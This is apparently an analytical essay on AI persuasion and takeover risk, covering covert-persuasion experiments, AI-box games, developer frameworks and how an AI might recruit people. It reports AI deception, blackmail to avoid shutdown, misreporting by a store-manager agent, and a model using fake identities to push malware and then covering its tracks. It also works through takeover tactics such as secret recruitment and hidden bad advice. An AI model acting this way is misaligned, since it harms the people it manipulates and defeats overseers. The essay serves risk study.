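Neither Tadepalli nor Linch could compare persuasion inside and outside an experiment on the same people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came close in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot for everyday use and randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. The second used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the topic arose naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

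Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), whereas the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Both models behind the chatbot, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were capable of larger effects. In a separate test, each moved people by more than half a standard deviation when it argued openly.

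Low reach explains some of the difference. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument. Being in that group raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an estimate for the people whom the chatbot did reach:

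0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This calculation assumes that the secret instructions changed views only through those conversations. The result is about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. So low reach reduced the effect by a factor of about two, and weaker persuasion of the people reached reduced it by another factor of about five.

The chatbot also had much less room to make its case in the covert conversations, where the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversations. If an AI persuades mainly by supplying many claims, as the earlier experiments suggest, a passing remark in a conversation about household bills should persuade people much less.

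Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which views should be easy to change and added platform features that created more openings to discuss it, both of which should have helped the chatbot. But they also kept its instructions restrained and gave the models no special training in persuasion, and the participants knew they were in a study. A determined company could probably do better than 0.034. It is less clear whether it could do ten times better without users noticing, because users rated even this mild version of the covert chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it afterwards.

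### The barriers, and how an AI might get past them

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

Few people choose to discuss politics with AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so. Even chatbot users rarely bring up politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01 percent.

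The reply is that chatbots are cheap to run and already have an enormous audience. Hackenburg says in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* that 900 million people talk with one each week. Simon himself cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but too small to transform campaigning.

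A low response rate also matters less to an AI that needs only a few helpers. If a million people received the campaign's text messages and responded at the same rates, 17,000 would reply, and between 1,700 and 3,400 would stay engaged for an hour or more. That would disappoint an election campaign, but Yudkowsky's AI needs only one person. But someone who enjoys a long chat about politics may refuse to do anything risky, and a million messages would be hard to keep secret.

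Once a conversation starts, the AI has to hold the person's attention. Tadepalli observes that a canvasser has to interest people before they close the door, whereas participants in an experiment have already agreed to listen. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* raised the same doubt in December 2025, because the most persuasive conversations in its research were long and full of information. Pushing harder may also put people off. Velez and colleagues generated openly persuasive replies to messages that users had sent the covert chatbot, and software that predicts which replies people like scored the open replies lower than the covert ones.

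Linch describes a study in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community whose members post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98 percent of the forum's users did. They also lied freely, posing at different times as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Many people condemned the study as unethical. Linch agrees, but thinks the lying makes it more realistic, since an AI trying to take over would lie too. The study shows that AI can be very persuasive outside a paid experiment. But members of that forum come to be argued with, so the AI did not have to win their attention as a canvasser does.

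Competing messages limit persuasion most in heavily contested politics. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election, and in the earlier conspiracy experiments, a second chatbot quickly reversed what the first had done. If every campaign has a persuasive AI, much of the effect may cancel out. But an AI attempting a takeover could make private requests instead, such as asking someone to collect a parcel or open an account, and no one is paid to argue against those. Only a colleague or relative who happened to hear about the request would be there to object, and the AI could ask its helper to tell nobody.

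Fading would matter less if an AI could choose when to talk to people. Among people who had an opening for a conversation about basic income within a day of the final survey, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.14 standard deviations on those the chatbot reached. The estimate fell to about 0.09 when they extended the period to a week. They warn against treating these figures as causal, because the people in each group differed in how they used the chatbot. Some changes do last, and Linch cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which talking to GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that was still present two months later.

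An AI might instead keep repeating its case. In the covert experiment, the third of participants whose earlier chats suggested the most openings for persuasion had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views moved no further. This is some evidence that repetition doesn't help, but even the first group averaged fewer than two brief conversations in eight weeks, far fewer than if an AI talked to a helper every day.

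Existing relationships may be the hardest barrier to persuasion outside experiments. People usually learn whom to trust from long acquaintance, so a stranger's message starts at a disadvantage. Tadepalli points out that participants in experiments tend to trust the AI from the start. In the covert experiment, people who had said they trusted the platform moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, though the difference could easily be chance. An AI could get around this barrier by building its own relationships with people. The small study of romance scams described earlier suggests that this can begin within a week, at least when people believe they are talking to a human.

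### Slow adoption and hidden effects

The effects may still be coming, since institutions are slow to change. The strongest evidence that AI beats professional persuaders appeared less than five months before the midterms, so campaigns had little time to hire suppliers, consult lawyers and redesign their operations. According to Tadepalli, only a few used chatbots to canvass voters. A poor result in the technology's first election is therefore weak evidence about how it will perform in later ones.

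An observation by Linch counts against this. Software engineers took up AI very quickly once it was good at their work. If it were equally good at persuasion, sales and marketing firms should be rushing to adopt it too, but as far as he can tell, they are adopting it at the ordinary pace for office jobs. These firms measure their revenue closely and have a strong incentive to notice a better salesperson. Slow adoption may explain part of the gap, but it is a poor explanation for industries that could profit immediately.

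The other possibility is that AI already influences people without anyone noticing. Velez and colleagues needed thousands of people and a randomly chosen comparison group to detect a shift of about one percentage point, and real elections have no comparison group of voters untouched by the campaign. People are also bad at recognizing when they have been persuaded. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 86 percent of participants in one study followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a part in their decision. Good advice often matches what someone would have done anyway, so the 86 percent does not by itself measure influence. The low rate of acknowledgement is more worrying, because it means that asking people whether AI swayed them will underestimate its influence.

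People may not know that they are talking to an AI. Faisal reports that in one of AISI's tests, adding a single instruction cut how often Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI, from close to 90 percent of the time to under 5 percent.

Still, hidden effects on the general public must be fairly small, or they would show up in polls. A one-point shift could decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge, but it is far from the control over public opinion that some scenarios imagine. They suggest that outside auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and watch for political changes in its answers. This should work reasonably well against a company that alters its chatbot for everyone, but much less well against an AI that misleads only a few carefully chosen people.

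### Influence with a purpose

Governments have been trying to use AI for persuasion for several years. OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads. Many got no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

AISI's overview cites more recent reports that bad actors are using AI to produce content for influence operations quickly and in many languages. This makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but it doesn't get people to read it. Tadepalli gives an example in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts that the accounts changed any minds, though this is his impression and not a measurement.

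A propagandist could look for an audience by older means, such as setting up a front organisation with real employees or placing articles with editors who did not know where they came from. Even then, wide circulation would show only that the material reached people, not that it changed their minds. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, so the most successful ones may be missing.

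Persuasion aimed at a few people may achieve more than propaganda aimed at millions. AISI's overview also lists reports of state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. An applicant has to convince only a recruiter and perhaps an interviewer, who are already looking for someone to hire. AI models have also deceived people to complete their assigned tasks, as ABC News reported in *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026).

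### Influence nobody planned

Some of the most serious reported effects of chatbots arose without any campaign to influence people. AISI states that widely available chatbots have influenced young people towards self-harm and dangerous behaviour. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Other private suits allege that the chatbot encouraged suicide or fed users' delusions. Even if proven, these allegations would not show how common such harm is.

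Emotional reliance is easier to study, because researchers can follow people over time. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes studies in which people came to seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Gausen, a researcher at AISI, compares the pattern to addiction. People became most attached when the AI showed a moderate level of relationship-seeking. Gausen worries that training that rewards what people prefer in the short term could produce this kind of attachment without any developer intending it.

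If the allegations are true, they weaken the claim that AI cannot affect people deeply outside an experiment. These users started the conversations and kept coming back, so the chatbot already had their attention. Many of the barriers that keep an unwanted text message from persuading a voter are absent when someone confides in a chatbot every night.

But harming people is different from controlling them. With hundreds of millions of users, even a very rare reaction will produce many cases, but nobody chooses who is affected or what they come to believe. Getting a technician at a particular laboratory to ignore a safety rule is much harder for an AI than having some strong effect on somebody. The difference shrinks if the AI can accept almost any helper, or if it talks to so many people that it can wait for a suitable one to become attached and then ask for something.

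### What would show that the gap is closing

The most direct evidence would come from repeating the eight-week experiment with newer models, more forceful instructions and training in persuasion. The covert effect is currently about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. If it rose to half, and users kept using the chatbot, the barriers would clearly be weakening. Election campaigns could run a similar test by randomly choosing which voters their chatbots contact, then comparing everyone on the contact list, including the great majority who never reply, with everyone left off it.

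Sales and fundraising firms may find out before researchers do whether AI persuasion works outside experiments. If AI earned them more than their best staff over a year, after counting refusals and lost customers, they would probably adopt it as fast as software companies did. For the takeover scenarios, stronger evidence would be a person making a sacrifice at an AI's request, weeks after it first contacted them and against their friends' advice. A few such cases might be put down to chance or to unusually vulnerable people. It would be much harder to explain away an AI that reliably got such help from people it had picked in advance.

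## How far persuasion could exceed the best humans

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean at least three things: persuading people better than any human can, winning over most people on most matters, or controlling anyone by sending them text. Evidence for one of these abilities does little to support the next, and debates often go wrong because one side defends the first while the other attacks the third.

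### Beating the best humans

In his December 2026 essay, Linch defends only the first claim. His tiers of persuasive ability include typical professionals, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating, and the best humans, such as Bill Clinton discussing politics in person or the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects. It would not need what Linch calls cognitive exploits, which are inputs that hijack a person's thinking as malicious code hijacks a computer.

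Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to reach this level of persuasion soon, and that many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover depend on it. An AI without robots or factories needs people to act for it, so persuasion would be most useful to it at the start.

He also counts kinds of influence that have little to do with winning an argument, such as changing what people expect others to do. A general who would never join a coup out of conviction might join if he believed that all the other generals already had. If each general believes this, it becomes true without anyone's values changing. None of the experiments described earlier tested anything like this.

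AI is already well ahead on the narrower task that researchers have tested. In the contests that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, the AI beat elite debaters by a wider margin than the debaters beat random online workers. Hackenburg's team warns that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and so might anyone the listener already knows and trusts.

Evolution gives a reason to expect less progress in persuasion than in other fields. One contributor to *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an online discussion, observes that persuading others, unlike proving theorems, has long helped people have children. Human persuaders may therefore be closer to the limit of what is possible than human mathematicians are. The contributor admits that AI's skill at legal argument and online debate counts against this. Evolution presumably also made people good at resisting persuasion,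 which would make them harder for a machine to persuade too.

The title of that discussion makes a claim of its own, that an AI would need only a small advantage over humans. Some invented numbers suggest otherwise. Suppose an AI persuades 1 person in 100 to help it with something illicit, and approaches 500 people who decide independently. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.99^500 = 0.993

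But if each person also has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting the approach, the chance that somebody reports it is the same 0.993. If the AI's success rate doubled to 1 in 50, it would need to approach only 250 people to have the same chance of finding a helper, but the chance of a report would still be 92 percent. At a success rate of 1 in 5, it would need to approach only about 20 people, and the chance of a report would fall to 18 percent. On these numbers, secret recruitment takes a large advantage in persuasion, but it becomes practical long before the AI can persuade most people.

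### The case for a ceiling

Sceptics doubt that skill at persuasion can grow without limit. Famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, which suggests that they succeeded because of their circumstances rather than a technique that works anywhere. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to. But careers are short and depend heavily on luck, so repeated successes would be rare even if the talent were real, which weakens the historical argument. Still, the third claim has no human example to build on.

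The more general argument for a limit on persuasion is that people have defences that better wording does not remove. They distrust strangers, forget what they heard, ask other people, and have interests of their own.

Distrust currently looks like the weakest of these limits. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Opponents also weren't especially hard to move in their own experiments. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to a policy and 3.7 among those fairly favourable, although people who already agree have less room to move. The lead was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0).

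Forgetting is a much stronger defence, since most of the AI's effect had faded when researchers checked five to ten months later. Consulting others can work within minutes, as it did when a second chatbot talked people out of a conspiracy theory that the first chatbot had promoted.

People's interests may be the hardest limit to get around. If a laboratory technician would lose her job for breaking a rule, an AI might convince her that the rule is pointless or that nobody will find out, but it can't argue away the consequences of being caught. It would have to deceive her about the risk or offer her something worth more than the job. Linch's definition of persuasion excludes plain payment, so an AI that couldn't persuade her in his sense could still pay her to break the rule.

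These defences count heavily against the second claim. Even in a paid study, on policies that few participants can have felt strongly about, 52 percent of those who initially opposed the policy the AI argued for still did not support it at the end of the conversation. The defences count less against the first claim, because an AI could be the best persuader in the world and still fail with most people, as the best human persuaders do.

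### What more facts could add

The experiments also allow a rough calculation of how much further the AI's present method could take it. Slowing the AI and shortening its messages cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. On the logarithmic relationship described earlier, each doubling of claims adds about the same amount. Going from 12 to 37 is 1.62 doublings, which gives

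4.2 ÷ 1.62 ≈ 2.6 percentage points per doubling

Gaining another 10 points the same way would take about 3.9 doublings, or roughly 540 claims in one conversation. The next table shows how quickly reading time grows. It assumes that people read 240 words a minute and that the AI writes as many words per claim as it did in the study, where it averaged 294 words a message over about six and a half exchanges.

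| Claims in one conversation | Gain over the AI in the study | Time needed to read them |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | none | 8 minutes |
| 74 | 2.6 pp | 16 minutes |
| 148 | 5.2 pp | 32 minutes |
| 296 | 7.8 pp | 64 minutes |
| 592 | 10.3 pp | 127 minutes |

The estimate of 540 claims is very uncertain. The 4.2-point difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 5.5 points, which puts the number of claims needed between about 290 and 2,000. Slowing the AI may also have made it less persuasive for reasons unrelated to the number of claims, in which case each claim has less effect and the AI would need more of them. The calculation also extrapolates the curve far beyond the data, and Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a rapid stream of claims overwhelms people with information.

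Even so, an AI can become only so much more persuasive just by supplying more facts. It soon reaches the limit of what the listener can read, and a faster computer does not raise that limit.

An AI could still improve in other ways, such as by choosing better facts. The debaters seem to have got more persuasion out of each claim than the slowed AI did, so there is probably some room for improvement. An AI could also speak or appear on video, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies that give little reason to expect a large gain. Video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages, and adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations made them no more persuasive.

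*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) argues that increasingly human-like systems could form ongoing relationships with their users and become more persuasive as a result. Whether the persuasive effects of repeated conversations add up is still an open question, and it matters more to the takeover scenarios than another test against human debaters would.

Many AIs acting together could make it harder for people to check a claim by asking others. Someone who doubts what a chatbot has told them may search online, post on a forum or ask a second chatbot. If copies of the same AI wrote the answers, they would look like independent agreement. Asking a colleague in person would still work, as long as the colleague doesn't rely on the same AI.

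### Advice that people have good reason to trust

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, argues that the ceiling argument is wrong to assume a persuader working against someone who resists. People will consult capable AIs because the advice is good, and following it will usually be in their interest. A misaligned AI could then slip in a bad recommendation among many good ones. Its success would depend on whether anyone notices something wrong and bothers to investigate.

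This would avoid most of the defences. The user has learned from experience to trust the adviser, has asked for the advice, and does not need to remember an argument after acting on it. But it works only for requests that resemble good advice. An AI that helps run a company could probably get the company to lease a building. If it got the company to do something that looks absurd or criminal, it would lose the trust its influence depended on.

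A reader of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* asked what catastrophic thing AIs would convince people of that human advisers would not have. The same reader expected developers to control what their AIs say on the largest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned. The objection is fair for most decisions, because leaders have always had bad advisers and have usually survived them. It is weaker when people can no longer check the advice. The reader did worry that AI might develop so fast that people can't follow events themselves and have to defer to AI advisers on strategy.

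### The AI-box games

In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a now famous test of the third claim, that a superintelligence could control anyone through text. He disagreed with people who argued that developers could easily contain a superintelligence by sealing it in a computer with only a text connection, because a human would refuse to let it out.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the rules of the game, in which one player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper. They exchange typed messages for two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking throughout. The AI wins if the gatekeeper agrees to release it. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, but may make threats within the story. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count, because the decision must be deliberate.

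Yudkowsky played five games, according to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*. He won both games he played in 2002. He later played three more for higher stakes, won the first, lost the other two and stopped.

Others have continued the games, with mixed results. A player called Tuxedage charged opponents $300 for a game, plus $750 if the AI won, and lost twice. Before one of those games, the gatekeeper worried that the AI player might use a loophole, such as announcing an algorithm that compels anyone who reads it to open the box. The two agreed on changes to the rules, and the gatekeeper held out for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports another pair of games, in which Tuxedage won once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI.

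The wins are evidence against the belief that no gatekeeper would ever open the box. Some gatekeepers gave in to human opponents, even though they could have won by repeating "no" for two hours.

But the games are weak evidence of how often a real guard would give in. The players chose to take part, and losing would have no terrible consequences. Yudkowsky's rules also forbid either player to reveal what happened without the other's consent, and he has never published his transcripts. So outsiders can't tell whether he won with an argument that would work on a real guard or with one that makes sense only in a game, such as the argument that a surprising result would get people to take AI risk seriously. He also played only five games. Even if they were a random sample, his three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

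The gatekeepers' victories are equally weak evidence of safety, because a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky and a real guard would have to hold out for years. The results suggest that some people can talk some others into a decision they had firmly intended not to make, as con artists had already shown, but they are not evidence that anyone can do this to everybody.

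### Altman's prediction

In an October 2023 post, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, which he said "may lead to some very strange outcomes." The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) said that the events of 2025 had proved him right, and warned of how dangerous "understanding" can be as a business model. This was premature as a judgment of AI's persuasive skill, because a chatbot can deeply affect people who confide in it without being more persuasive than a gifted human. Stronger support came in June 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had beaten the elite debaters. Altman's prediction has come true if superhuman persuasion means winning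 short text arguments against experts, but AI has not yet met Linch's broader standard.

Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research. He changed his estimate after a November 2026 report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The order matters for takeover scenarios. An AI that was superhuman at persuasion but had few other advantages might gain influence while people could still outthink it in most respects. If automated research came first, persuasion would be one of many possible strengths, and an AI that was bad at it might find another way to take over or soon improve.

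Altman has come to worry more about accidental persuasion by AI than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (October 2025). Linch's definition also includes some unplanned influence, such as sycophancy, where training has made a model flatter its users although the model may have no plan to influence them.

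### How developers treat the risk

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model acquires them. The companies agree fairly closely on biological weapons but not on persuasion.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made persuasion one of four tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the tracked categories to three and dropped persuasion. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explained that it would handle the risk by other means, including its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

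Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that with this change OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even included persuasion in its research categories, which cover possible severe risks that it does not yet track.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls this threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, arguing that the harm would unfold fairly slowly and society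 could defend itself.

Google DeepMind tests for manipulation with randomised experiments. In one design (Google DeepMind, 2026), some participants interact with a model explicitly told to steer them, some with a model not explicitly told to do so, and some with material that involves no AI. The team measures both how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it. The distinction is useful because safety training might reduce a model's attempts without reducing its ability.

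Anthropic has never included persuasion in its voluntary thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) acknowledged the risk in a footnote but called the ability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has no threshold for persuasion, but recommends that developers of sufficiently powerful AI gather evidence that their models are not inclined to manipulate users.

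The law has narrowed these differences, at least on paper. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among four risks that providers should always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic's separate compliance framework, published in December 2025 in response to a Californian law, also covers harmful manipulation. So does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both the Californian and the European rules, but it sets tiers of severity for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control and none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

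Part of the remaining disagreement is about measurement. Companies designed these frameworks for disasters with a clear cause and countable harm. OpenAI's legal framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Manipulation rarely produces such an incident. Unlike a recipe for a nerve agent, persuasion also has good uses, such as persuading people to eat better, an example given by Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind. A company therefore can't simply train the ability away. It needs a way to tell harmful uses from helpful ones.

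The companies also focus on different sources of manipulation. DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, where the danger comes from people who use or steal the model. OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense against such people, because an influence campaign needs many messages and leaves traces, but it makes less sense against a misaligned AI that needs to mislead only the few employees who decide whether it is safe. Anthropic's 2026 policy comes closest to addressing that case, recommending that once AI can automate most AI research, risk assessors allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

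## Reaching the internet, money and people who will act

Even a very persuasive AI needs a way to reach people and something useful for them to do. Older scenarios treated reaching people as a serious hurdle. The AI in Yudkowsky's AI-box games has to persuade someone to let it out, and the one in Bostrom's 2014 book has to escape confinement before it can gather resources of its own. In both, the AI's makers have not connected it to the outside world.

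Companies connected their models to the internet because customers pay for models that have access to it. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps without supervision. They browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and in December opened them to those paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each Dot runs on its own cloud machine with a browser, and plugins link it to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can both reach a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). Forlini calls Muse popular and mentions a similar agent from a startup called Instinct.

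Companies compete to give AI assistants more access because an assistant that can open your inbox is more useful than one that cannot. No AI had to persuade a gatekeeper to grant this access. Some access also comes by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems after a mistake had left them connected to the internet.

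### What a connection leaves out

A Dot works through one person's accounts on a computer that OpenAI controls, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions. The user can disconnect an account, and OpenAI can shut the agent down. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario need computers that nobody can switch off, which a consumer agent doesn't have, even if it can open many apps.

An AI agent also has no legal identity, so somebody else's name has to be on the lease, the company register and the bank account. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system grants personhood to an AI that hires someone. An agent can spend what its user allows, but its earnings belong to whoever runs it, and permission to buy groceries does not give it the budget for a data centre. Finally, an agent cannot do physical work itself.

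A cooperative human can supply all of this. One person can own the company, sign for the servers and carry the boxes. An AI could try to recruit such people by paying them honestly, deceiving them about who is asking, pressuring them or winning their sincere support. There is some public evidence on each method, but its quality varies widely.

### Paying people

Andon Labs puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that when the company's café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. At the company's San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay.

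Luna also managed the shop erratically. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that Luna made false statements about what it had done in the shop, surveilled employees and, because of system errors, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire strangers for single jobs. Its home page advertises more than 787,000 profiles, and Semafor mentions more than 11,000 job advertisements. Semafor also describes a very modest but complete example of an AI getting something physical done, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that supplies were low and paid a person to deliver beer.

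The totals are much less impressive when examined closely. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected every job post visible on the site on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*.

| RentAHuman, 20 February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Job posts | 303 |
| Posts made through automated channels | 99 |
| Posts marked "completed" | 37 |
| Completed posts that record at least one worker | 2 |
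| Places for workers across all posts | 12,049 |
| Places taken | 295 |
| Applications | 50,953 |

One post can offer 500 places for the same small task, such as following a social media account, so the widely repeated figures of 11,000 or 12,000 jobs probably count places. The 295 must also be places, because more than half the posts were still open and Mehta and Deshkumar's own breakdown counts workers, although they describe the 295 as job posts at one point. Those 295 places are 2.4 percent of what the site offered.

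There were about 173 applications for every place taken. People were willing to work for an unknown employer, at a median price of $25, but the site lacked employers who followed through. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who had the same experience and earned nothing in two days. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

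The channel used to post a job also doesn't prove whether an AI was hiring, because a person can post through an automated channel and an AI agent using an ordinary browser looks like a person. The figures also date from the site's first weeks. The company has since used the website of its backer, Y Combinator, to describe other deployments, including an AI-managed laundromat.

### Hiding who is asking

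The best-known case of an AI deceiving a hired worker is from a test of GPT-4 that OpenAI published in March 2023. Testers from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, gave the model a task that required getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. The model messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not admit that it was. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

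A researcher suggested the site and operated the browser, because the model couldn't. People often leave this out and retell the story as one about an AI that thought of hiring a human by itself. The model did come up with the lie without being told to lie.

In 2026 an AI agent may not need to lie to hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 posts on RentAHuman were labelled "human", including every post from an automated channel, so workers had no reliable way to know whether a person or an AI agent had hired them. Some posts sought help with fraud, impersonation and other abuse. The clearest cases pointed to people using automation, and the evidence for agents acting beyond what their owners wanted was only suggestive.

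### Pressure

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In the most famous scenario, the model reads that an executive will shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Telling models not to do such things made blackmail less frequent but did not eliminate it.

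Those percentages come from a test in which the researchers put the compromising message where the model would read it and deliberately left few other ways to avoid the shutdown. Because the executive wasn't real, the study measured only whether models would make a threat, not whether the threat would have worked. It might not have, because being blackmailed by a model is a strong reason to shut it down.

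In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking the character of a volunteer who had rejected its code. The volunteer helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python, and he rejected the code because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he describes the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. Instead, he wrote about it publicly. The agent's owner was unknown at first but later came forward, so some of the aggression may have come from how a human had set up the agent.

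### Allies who mean it

A sincere supporter would be more useful to an AI than someone it had hired or frightened, because a supporter has little reason to report it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that LaMDA, a chatbot he was testing, was sentient. He told WIRED that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had invited one to his home to talk to it. After he went public, Google dismissed him, citing breaches of its employment and data security policies. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and so many users protested that the company soon restored it for paying customers.

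Lemoine lost his job after speaking up for an AI, but nothing suggests that LaMDA had chosen him or had any use for him. The GPT-4o users mostly wanted a product back. Andon Labs comes closer to the ally that Karnofsky imagines, since it openly and deliberately lends its legal standing to AI agents, though it can withdraw it at any moment. There is no public case of an AI recruiting a loyal helper for a plan of its own.

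### The maintainer incident

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. It deliberately left internet access on and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, from 10 of the 122 runs.

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the worst case. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also told the maintainer that a warning about it was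 unfair.

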